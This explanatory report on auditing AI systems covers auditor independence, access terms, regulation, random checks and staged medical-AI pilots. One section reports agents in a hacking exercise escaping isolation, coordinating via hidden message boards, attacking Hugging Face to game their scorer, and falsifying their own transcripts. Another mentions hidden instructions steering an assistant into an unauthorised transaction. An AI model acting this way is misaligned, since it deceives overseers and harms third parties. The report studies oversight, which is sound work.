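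The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the recorded preferences 60 per cent of the time, but only at its maximum reasoning effort. At low effort it scored 48 per cent. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so the best result is only just better than chance, and no other model clearly beat chance.

Some of the models' trouble came from faults that a consistency check can detect. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

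A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which fits the paper's schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. With more time, experts might agree more often, which would give the test a more reliable standard for measuring the models.

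Models do much better on a research task where experiments provide the answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The test measured how much computing power a model needed to match the best human expert's score on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict the results from TASTE, because designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals. But Sherburn could measure how well the models performed, whereas Baig and colleagues could measure only how often the models agreed with ten researchers.

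## Independence, access terms and legal duties

Auditors need money, time and usually the organisation's permission to have experts verify a model's answers or to follow up the claimants it passed over. The terms of the audit determine how much of each they get. Suppose the city in the running example hires an auditor for two weeks to check that its welfare model matches the published design, and keeps the right to approve the report. The auditor could carefully and honestly confirm the match, but the report would not cover whether the model flags the right people, because the city asked only about the design.

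### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Evidence about AI auditors is limited, so Raji and colleagues collected studies of auditors and inspectors in older fields such as finance, pollution and food safety. The strongest is a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool distributed by the government than when they were paid by the firm they were auditing. The trial also assigned auditors to plants at random and had a second team recheck some of their readings, so the improvement can't be attributed to the change in payment alone.

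Letting the audited party choose its auditor can also weaken the auditor's independence. Car owners who can pick their own inspector tend to pick lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car. Stations with more chances to sell owners other services were also more likely to pass cars that exceeded emissions limits. The best-known case is Enron, an American energy company that bought both auditing and consulting from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Many people think Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

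In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were also more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Forcing companies to change auditors could reduce this familiarity, but the evidence that it helps is mixed, because a new auditor also knows less about the company.

These findings probably apply more strongly to an AI system whose outputs nobody can check. In Gujarat, a second reading at the same chimney could expose a lenient auditor, but rechecking the welfare model's outputs can't expose an auditor who cleared it too easily if nobody has the correct answers.

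An oversight body can also inspect the auditors. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of firms that audit public companies. One study found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, who mostly had foreign clients. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a second study found that the inspections pushed weaker auditors out of the market. Raji and colleagues surveyed established third-party audit schemes and found that all those that let the audited party choose and pay its auditor require the auditor to be accredited. In 2022 they found no clear view of who was qualified to audit an algorithm.

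Independence doesn't make auditors consistent. Food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, though training and peer review reduced the disagreement.

### Who sets the questions, and what an organisation can withhold

HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and controlled its scope. According to Raji and colleagues, the auditors reviewed documents about only one of the company's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. The auditors therefore could not have discovered whether the software was rejecting suitable applicants. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

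An organisation can also shape the findings by choosing what the auditor sees. A study of monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that its audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Notice of a visit can have the same effect. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients rated them as cleaner during inspection periods.

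Companies usually cite trade secrets and privacy as their reasons for withholding material. The concern about trade secrets is real. Goyal and colleagues point out that even someone who can only query a model may be able to work out features of its design, extract some of its training data or use its answers to train a rival.

Trade-secret law generally protects information as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a company can show a secret to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement without losing that protection. Companies can therefore reasonably insist on such an agreement, but trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse an audit. Raji and colleagues note that every audit scheme they surveyed gives auditors some access to confidential information. They suggest controlled access as a compromise. In the US government's face-recognition tests, for example, companies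 run their models through a purpose-built interface, which protects the models from inspection.

A confidentiality agreement has its own cost, since an auditor may find a fault and be unable to tell the people it affects.

Privacy is harder to deal with because the records are about other people, who haven't agreed to an audit. Data-protection law stopped Amsterdam from giving reporters its applicants' files, though the city could still run the reporters' code and return totals. In the running example, privacy is a good reason for the city to remove names from the case files, but a much weaker reason to withhold all the results of past investigations, because the city could release those as totals too.

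### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, carrying out long series of actions on their own, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

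The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to hide their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercises had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It set the period under study as 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how good the company's investigation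 and planned fixes were.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR thinks outside investigators need for a thorough inquiry. The table compares that with the access they had in this case.

| What METR thinks investigators need | What they had |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
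| Complete transcripts | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, by the third visit |
| To interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| To search the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could only study the records of what the model had already done. They could not rerun it in the same situation with one detail changed to see whether it behaved differently.

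The original plan was for two days of work. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a second two-day visit, the investigators tested how complete this set was by sampling random messages from the message board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

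OpenAI then invited the investigators back for two more days and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the message board's name. This time they could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in those transcripts. Matching messages to transcripts in this way is a good check, and other auditors could do the same wherever they have two separate records of the same events.

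The extra visits changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, showed an agent running one command when it had run another. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out having missed better forgeries.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), far too long for three people to read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They report that it made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. They also say they could not have done the work in that time without AI help.

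OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from cuts the report points out.

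METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, it says its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. A rule against taking the company's money would not have removed this pressure.

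OpenAI published its own technical report, which covers some of what the investigators had agreed not to examine. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and also noticed instances of disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. The company accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and an outside investigator might well have wanted to ask why they didn't. OpenAI also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings.

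METR's outside investigation added to OpenAI's account of the intrusion, even though OpenAI set the terms. OpenAI writes that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and that stealing answers was a lesser goal.

No law required OpenAI to give outside investigators access. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting in California, where the definition of a reportable incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. METR calls the investigation an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind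 of access that America's transport-crash investigators get, by law if necessary. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation twice when the data proved incomplete, but it had no obligation to do so, and the planned two days would have produced a much poorer account.

### What current rules ask an auditor to check

An auditor can check whether an organisation followed its procedures, whether its claims are true, or whether its system's outputs are valid. Most current rules focus on procedures.

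The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether they have met their duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks their services create, and kept any promises they made in codes of conduct. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and an auditor can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company still chooses its auditor, which Raji and colleagues criticised when the law was a proposal.

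One of the duties comes close to addressing validity, because it requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any software they use to moderate content. An auditor can check that the figures exist and ask how the platform calculated them, but the Act's audit article doesn't explicitly require the auditor to relabel a sample of posts to check whether the figures are right.

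The EU's AI Act, which is coming into force in stages, has the opposite weakness. Its rules for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and public benefits, do cover outputs, since they require an appropriate level of accuracy and make developers declare how accurate their systems are. But most of these developers assess their own compliance, and the Act requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems. For general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model. The company neither chooses nor pays these evaluators. The Commission can use this power to check compliance or investigate serious risks across the EU, so an ordinary dispute about whether a model summarises case files correctly would probably not qualify.

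Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require independent audits of the largest developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York don't require them. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

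The developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the audit report must cover the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material deviations from the law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions, though it can impose its own confidentiality rules.

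These terms are better in some respects than those METR had, but they support an audit of a narrower question. What is "reasonably necessary" depends on what the auditor has to check. If a developer has promised to run a certain safety test on each new model, the auditor needs records showing that it did. A developer that always runs a weak test could therefore get a favorable audit. The law is also aimed at very large harms. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk to include a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The harm from a chatbot giving claimants wrong advice about their benefits would normally fall far below that threshold.

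The White House accord is voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later. The controls are partly meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

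Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who can do them, but the gap still matters because a company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge whether they work.

| Rule | Who chooses the auditor | Procedures | Stated claims | Validity of outputs |
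|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The platform | Yes | Promises in codes of conduct | At most, error rates of moderation software |
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | No outside auditor | Developer checks | Developer checks | Developer checks accuracy |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission | Yes | Where relevant to compliance | Possible when investigating serious risks |
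| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Yes | The developer's safety commitments | Not directly |
| White House accord | The company | Safety controls | Not defined | Not defined |

New York City's hiring law at least requires auditors to publish figures about a tool's results, but those figures don't concern validity either.

### Combining access with independence

The case for letting organisations hire their own auditors is mostly practical. A company will show more to someone under contract whom it can sue for a leak. Pymetrics let its chosen auditors read its source code, which few companies would give to a journalist. An auditor who returns each year also learns how a complicated system fits together, which can take a long time on a large platform.

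A third-party auditor is free to ask questions that the organisation would rather avoid or hasn't thought of. For years, the US government's regular tests of face-recognition software did not measure differences between demographic groups. They began to after *Gender Shades*, an outside audit, found large gaps in commercial systems. The government's testers then reported that the risk of misidentification could be up to 100 times higher for Asian and African American people than for white men. But outsiders often have to work with whatever is public, sometimes under threat of legal action. No outsider could have read the OpenAI agents' transcripts without the company's help.

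Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor and that a central fund pay. An oversight board would set standards and discipline auditors who broke them. Vetted auditors would get controlled access to confidential systems. A public register would hold at least a summary of every audit, so that a company couldn't hide a bad one. They also want a national database of complaints about algorithms to help decide which systems to audit first, much as American drug regulators use reports of side effects.

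Audits under a public board would be expensive. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules that followed Enron. Regulators also lack staff with the right skills. And a public board can ask too narrow a question as easily as a company can, as the face-recognition tests showed, so outsiders would still need a way to investigate their own questions.

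Goyal and colleagues suggest that if a company won't reveal a model's internal calculations, an auditor could ask for more queries or computing power instead. In their experiments, this substitution worked fairly well for measuring a gap between groups, but badly for catching a developer who swaps the model's answers. They also see a choice between a few evaluators working inside companies with deep access and many outsiders with less access but more independence. A regulator could use both, having the insiders check what only they can see and letting the outsiders decide what to investigate.

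For the welfare model, a regulator could choose the auditor, pay it from a common fund and ask it to assess whether the scores are valid. The city could share its investigation results under a confidentiality agreement that lets the auditor publish totals without the city's approval. The auditor would then have all the city's relevant records, but they would contain no results for recipients who had never been investigated.

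## Collecting the evidence an audit lacks

To learn about the people its model passed over, the city has to check some of them. The tool in the earlier example flagged 1,000 of 10,000 benefit claims, and investigators found 300 of those wrong. That left open whether the tool had caught 3 per cent of all wrong claims or 100 per cent. Now suppose a program picks 300 of the 9,000 unflagged claims at random, and investigators find 6 of them wrong:

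wrong claims missed = 9,000 × (6 ÷ 300) = 180

share caught = 300 ÷ (300 + 180) = about 62 per cent

### What random checks cost

Another random sample might have contained 3 wrong claims, or 10. The table therefore gives 95 per cent ranges, and shows how they would change if a smaller or larger sample had the same 2 per cent error rate.

| Unflagged claims checked | Found wrong | Wrong claims missed | Share caught |
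|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 22 to 634 | 32% to 93% |
| 300 | 6 | 66 to 387 | 44% to 82% |
| 1,200 | 24 | 116 to 267 | 53% to 72% |

With 300 checks, the auditor can rule out that the tool catches nearly everything and that it does no better than picking claims at random, which would catch 10 per cent. The checks add 30 per cent to the investigators' workload. Halving the width of the range would take about four times as many checks and more than double the workload.

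The auditor learns much less about small groups. If a tenth of the unflagged claims come from people with disabilities, a sample of 300 will include about 30 of them. Even if 2 per cent of their claims are wrong, the auditor will more likely than not find no wrong claims among those 30. To compare groups, the auditor needs a stratified sample, which means drawing a separate random sample from each group and weighting the results by group size.

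Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one to test a model that looks for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk in 2024/25 as random selection. To turn such a figure into a share caught, an auditor also has to know how many cases the model flags:

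share caught = (times better than random) × (share of cases flagged)

In the running example, 30 per cent of flagged claims are wrong, compared with an estimated 4.8 per cent of all claims, so a flagged claim is 6.25 times as likely to be wrong as one chosen at random. Because the tool flags 10 per cent of claims, it again catches about 62 per cent of the wrong ones. If the DWP model flagged 5 per cent of advances, it would catch about 15 per cent of the risky ones.

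The department made 1.4 million advances that year, worth £0.8 billion, and estimates that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of that, so it is hard to say how much of the problem the model could solve. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* puts the model's estimated savings at £4.4 million. It also reports that the model referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review, so a model can beat random selection and still treat some groups worse.

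Unfinished checks can spoil a random sample. Suppose 20 of the 300 claimants have moved or don't reply. If all 20 claims are wrong, the estimated share caught falls from 62 to 28 per cent, before allowing for sampling error. An auditor who drops those 20 from the count assumes that people who can't be reached are like everyone else.

### Investigating people nobody suspects

Of the 300 people in the sample, 294 had done nothing wrong, and the city had no reason to suspect any of them. American tax officials have faced the same objection to random audits for decades, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random group of taxpayers to improve the formulas it uses to choose its other audits. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024), from the office that represents taxpayers within the IRS, calls these taxpayers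 "guinea pigs". They often pay a professional to represent them, spend considerable time collecting documents, and go through the stress of an audit.

For about a decade, the IRS didn't carry out random audits regularly and so couldn't update its formulas. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2021) thinks that, as a result, more people who had paid correctly probably faced audits, and the audits brought in less money. The office recommends keeping the random audits and compensating the people who go through them. Its *2025 Purple Book* (2024) cites a 1995 proposal in Congress to compensate them with a tax credit of up to $3,000.

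This seems right for the welfare office too. Its tool already sends investigators to 700 people with correct claims in every batch of 10,000, and without random checks the city can't know whether that burden achieves much. But the city should make the checks as light as it can. Investigators could start with payroll and tax records and contact claimants only if something doesn't match. The city could also tell claimants they were chosen at random and keep paying them during the check.

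Random checks are harder to justify when the outcome can be learned only by changing the decision. A bank, for example, would have to lend to applicants it wanted to reject. It can limit its losses by lending to a few applicants who scored just below the cut-off, but then it learns only about people near that score. A court could not reasonably release dangerous defendants at random to test a bail algorithm.

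### Hiding the score from the reviewer

Even with a perfect random sample, investigators' mistakes can badly distort the estimate when wrong claims are rare. If investigators wrongly find against 1 in 100 people whose claims are correct, about 3 of the 6 claims they judged wrong in the sample will actually be correct. The tool would then have missed about 90 wrong claims instead of 180, and caught about 77 per cent of all wrong claims.

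The score may cause some of these mistakes. To measure this, the city can split the 1,000 flagged claims at random and hide the score from the investigators who handle one half. Suppose investigators find 150 of 500 claims wrong when they see the score, and 120 of 500 when they don't. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so the score has probably influenced the findings. The auditor should use the lower figure, which puts the tool's precision at 24 per cent instead of 30.

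To prevent the problem in future, the city can mix flagged and unflagged files together and remove the scores before anyone reviews them. This takes little work, though a reviewer may still guess which files the tool flagged, for example from a warning letter to the claimant. Having two people review some files separately takes more work but shows how far they disagree. Neither measure helps if all the reviewers misunderstand a rule in the same way.

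### Trials before anyone acts on the scores

The city can also test a model before it affects anybody. In a silent trial, the model scores incoming claims for a few months while staff work as usual without seeing the scores. The city stores the scores and investigates a random sample of all the claims, so it doesn't only learn the outcomes of claims that the old process selected. The main drawback is delay, but testing on live claims is worthwhile because results on old files can be misleading. In Amsterdam, the bias in the model reversed during the pilot.

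A silent trial doesn't show how people will react to the model. Investigators may defer to its scores, and claimants may learn which answers attract attention. Finding out requires using the model for real decisions, preferably starting with a small number of people and close supervision.

### Staged release in Utah

In the autumn of 2026, Utah allowed Nolla Health, a New York company, to have an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne. The app serves adults, examines photos of the face and questionnaire answers, and can choose only from approved topical treatments. It doesn't treat severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Physicians check less of the system's work as the pilot goes on, but that article and the company's own account, in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for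 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), differ on the details.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Company's account in ABC News |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Two physicians do so independently |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | A physician reviews every case at least weekly |
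| Afterwards | A physician reviews a sample every week | A physician reviews a 10% sample every month, plus every escalation or side effect |

The company says that to move to the next stage, it must get the state's written approval and meet targets that include 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. This staged approach is a sensible way to limit harm, because a bad system would reach few patients before somebody noticed, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

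One reason is the small sample. Suppose the first stage produces 100 prescriptions. A system with a true physician agreement rate of only 93 per cent would still have a 29 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations, but a system with a true rate of 96 per cent would fall short of 95 about a fifth of the time. If none of the 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions could still be as high as 3 per cent. Physicians can also stop a bad prescription in the first stage, so a clean record there would be partly due to them.

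In the last stage, physicians see few of the decisions. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 5 are bad, a 10 per cent sample has only a 41 per cent chance of including any of them. The company's promise to review every case with a side effect helps, but some patients will stop using a cream that doesn't work and never mention it.

Agreement is also a substitute for the outcome that matters, which is whether the patient's skin improves without harm. Neither published target measures this. The app already scans patients' faces, so the company could ask for another scan after three months and have dermatologists compare the scans without knowing who prescribed the treatment. Learning whether the AI does as well as a doctor would require comparing its patients with similar patients treated by doctors.

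Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, shows how hard it is to interpret physicians' agreement with an AI. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months, when physicians still reviewed the AI's decisions. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It referred the other 28 per cent to a physician, who agreed with the referral 69 per cent of the time and otherwise thought the AI too cautious. Overall, physicians agreed with about 85 per cent of its decisions.

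The company also reports a more favourable result, in which at least one of two physicians approved 97 per cent of recommended renewals. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first wanted more information before renewing, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it.

The reviewers judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, as TechTarget notes. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might approve the renewal without knowing about it. The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that a renewal often depends on whether the patient's condition has changed, side effects have appeared or a blood test is overdue. To catch what the AI missed, a physician would have to interview some patients again without seeing the AI's notes.

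Clinicians also disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement with an AI anyone should expect. Slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with each other. A third Utah pilot, which covers some psychiatric prescriptions, requires much higher agreement. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, its operator, Legion, needs more than 98 per cent agreement on the first 250 requests and 99 per cent on the next 1,000. The larger second stage makes this a much better test than Nolla's, since a system with a true rate of 98 per cent would have only about a 1 per cent chance of passing it. But if physicians agree with each other about 91 per cent of the time, as the refill results suggest, 99 per cent agreement with an AI may mean that the cases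 are easy or that the reviewers are approving too readily.

It matters who the reviewers are. Doctronic's own physicians supplied its results, and Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team overseeing its pilot. Eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot and said it had learned of the partnership only once the system was live. The state has since started an independent evaluation of Doctronic and added outside validation of the company's data. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replies to the letter.

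### Finding errors once a system is in use

After release, most of the evidence comes from people who notice that something has gone wrong. The table shows what each common source of this evidence can reveal, what it costs and what it misses.

| Measure | What it can find | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of outcomes | Changes in how often flagged claims prove wrong | Steady record-keeping | Errors in cases nobody checks |
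| Incident reports | New kinds of harm | Staff to sort and follow up reports | Harm that nobody connects with the system |
| Appeals | Wrong decisions against people | Staff to reopen cases | Errors in people's favour, and decisions people never hear about |
| Outside researchers | Faults the organisation didn't look for | Secure access to data | Faults visible only in records they can't get |
| Whistleblowers | Faults that managers conceal | Legal protection for staff | Faults that nobody inside knows about |
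| Investigation after an incident | The cause of a known failure | Storing logs and old versions of the model | Failures that never come to light |

Monitoring results are the easiest to misread. If the share of flagged claims that prove wrong falls from 30 to 20 per cent, the tool may have got worse, claimants may have become more careful, or investigators may have become more lenient. If the share stays at 30 per cent, the tool may still be missing more wrong claims than before. The city can track these missed claims by checking 25 random unflagged claims every month. One month's results would mean little, but a year's would give the same range as the sample of 300, as long as the tool hadn't changed during the year. For systems that change quickly, Brundage and colleagues recommend combining automated monitoring with occasional deep reviews and an extra review after any major update or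 serious incident.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but an auditor can't calculate an error rate from them. About three months into the refill pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. A clinician still had to authorise every request at that point, so the lack of reported incidents is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone. The office said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

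Appeals are valuable because the person affected often knows facts that the file lacks. A claimant can produce the payslip that the city misread. But some groups appeal less often than others. Suppose the city wrongly cuts the benefits of 50 people in each of two groups, and 30 people in the first group appeal but only 10 in the second, perhaps because fewer people in the second group can read the language of the decision letter. If all the appeals succeed, an auditor who counted successful appeals would think the city had made three times as many wrongful cuts in the first group.

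Many people whom a tool wrongly passes over never find out. Nobody tells a sick patient whom a health tool ranks too low that a nurse would otherwise have called. An overpaid claimant whom the welfare tool misses has no reason to complain. Whistleblowers can't supply the missing evidence either, because nobody in the welfare office knows which of the 9,000 unflagged claims are wrong.

Outside researchers could look for such people if they had the data and didn't fear a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith safety research if it follows established good practice. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from large platforms, while the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no such access to high-risk systems. They want the law to give journalists and campaign groups access too.

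By the time a failure is discovered, the evidence may be gone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Somebody might have corrupted the model's training data or the documents it consults, hidden instructions in a message it read, or exploited weak controls on transactions. A model update could also be the cause.

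The firm has logs of what the assistant read and did, so it can look for a corrupted document or a hidden instruction, but it can't inspect the model. The model's supplier can check the training data. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers has to experiment on a substitute model and can reach only a tentative conclusion. All three may struggle to repeat the failure, because the same model can respond differently to the same request and the supplier may have updated it without telling anyone. The text the model was using when it acted may disappear within moments unless the firm has a way to save it, which an auditor can check before anything goes wrong.

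### Tying the audit to the system in use

An audit is of little use if the company later runs a different model. One safeguard is to place evaluators inside the company, where they can watch updates as they happen and choose cases to examine without giving notice. METR's investigators learned only on their third visit that OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own records, and an evaluator who had been there throughout might have found out sooner. But embedded evaluators may come to see things as their hosts do. Inspectors in older industries were more lenient with sites they already knew. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and the same rule would suit embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators also cannot supply the missing outcomes needed to check whether the system's outputs were correct.

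Logs are a cheaper source of evidence. For each case, the city should record the inputs, the model version, the score, the time and what staff did next. But the city writes these logs itself and can leave things out, so an auditor should compare them with a separate record, such as the claimant's copy of a decision letter.

Cryptographic proofs are a stricter safeguard, and they let the organisation keep its model secret. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe the usual arrangement, which would work like this for the welfare office:

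1. The city publishes a commitment, a code that it calculates from the model's weights and a random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the city can't later find a different model that matches it.
2. The auditor tests the model behind the commitment and, if satisfied, signs the commitment.
3. Each time the city scores a claim, it also produces a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces anyone who checks it that the committed model gives this score for this input, while revealing nothing else about the model.

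Suppose the model scores a claim at 0.2 and the proof is valid. The auditor then knows that the city didn't swap the model or alter the score. But if the file lists the claimant's monthly income as $900 when it was $1,400, the proof will still be valid. Like the lender's proofs for its credit scores, the proof shows where an output came from but doesn't show that the output is true. Each score also requires extra computing to prove.

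A proof can also cover the audit itself, by showing that the committed model reached a certain accuracy on the auditor's test cases. But Luck and colleagues show that a provider who knows the test cases in advance can prepare a model that passes with almost perfect accuracy and then gets most new cases wrong, even when those cases come from the same population. Six of the nine recently published methods they examined were at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography still works as intended, but it proves the model's accuracy only on the auditor's test cases.

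The same danger exists without cryptography, because an organisation can give an auditor different answers from the ones it gives the public. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that an organisation that knows what the auditor will compare its answers with can always appear both fair and honest. An auditor with a private set of cases and their correct answers can catch some of this manipulation, because answers altered to look fair will more often be wrong.

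Both papers therefore lead to similar advice. The organisation should commit to its model before anyone reveals the test, and the auditor should use fresh cases and keep the answers private. The 300 randomly checked claims could serve as such a test if the auditor's own staff investigated them, because the city would know the answers if its investigators did the work. Once the city has seen the cases, the auditor needs new ones for the next audit, so the expense is a continuing one.

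### Liability and insurance

Liability rules determine who pays when a system causes harm, and insurance spreads that cost. Both can make an organisation more careful, but somebody still has to find the errors. Suppose again that the city wrongly cuts the benefits of 100 people, and each of them loses $2,000. If only 40 appeal and all of them win their money back, the city pays $80,000 for $200,000 of harm. An insurer that bases its premium on past payouts will count only the $80,000 and miss the losses of the other 60 people. It will also miss the 180 or so wrong claims that the tool failed to catch, because people who keep an overpayment have no reason to sue.

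It also has to be clear who is covered and for what. After the pilot had begun, Utah officials had Doctronic's terms and conditions revised to clarify liability. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require the leading AI companies they buy from to carry explicit cover for those risks.

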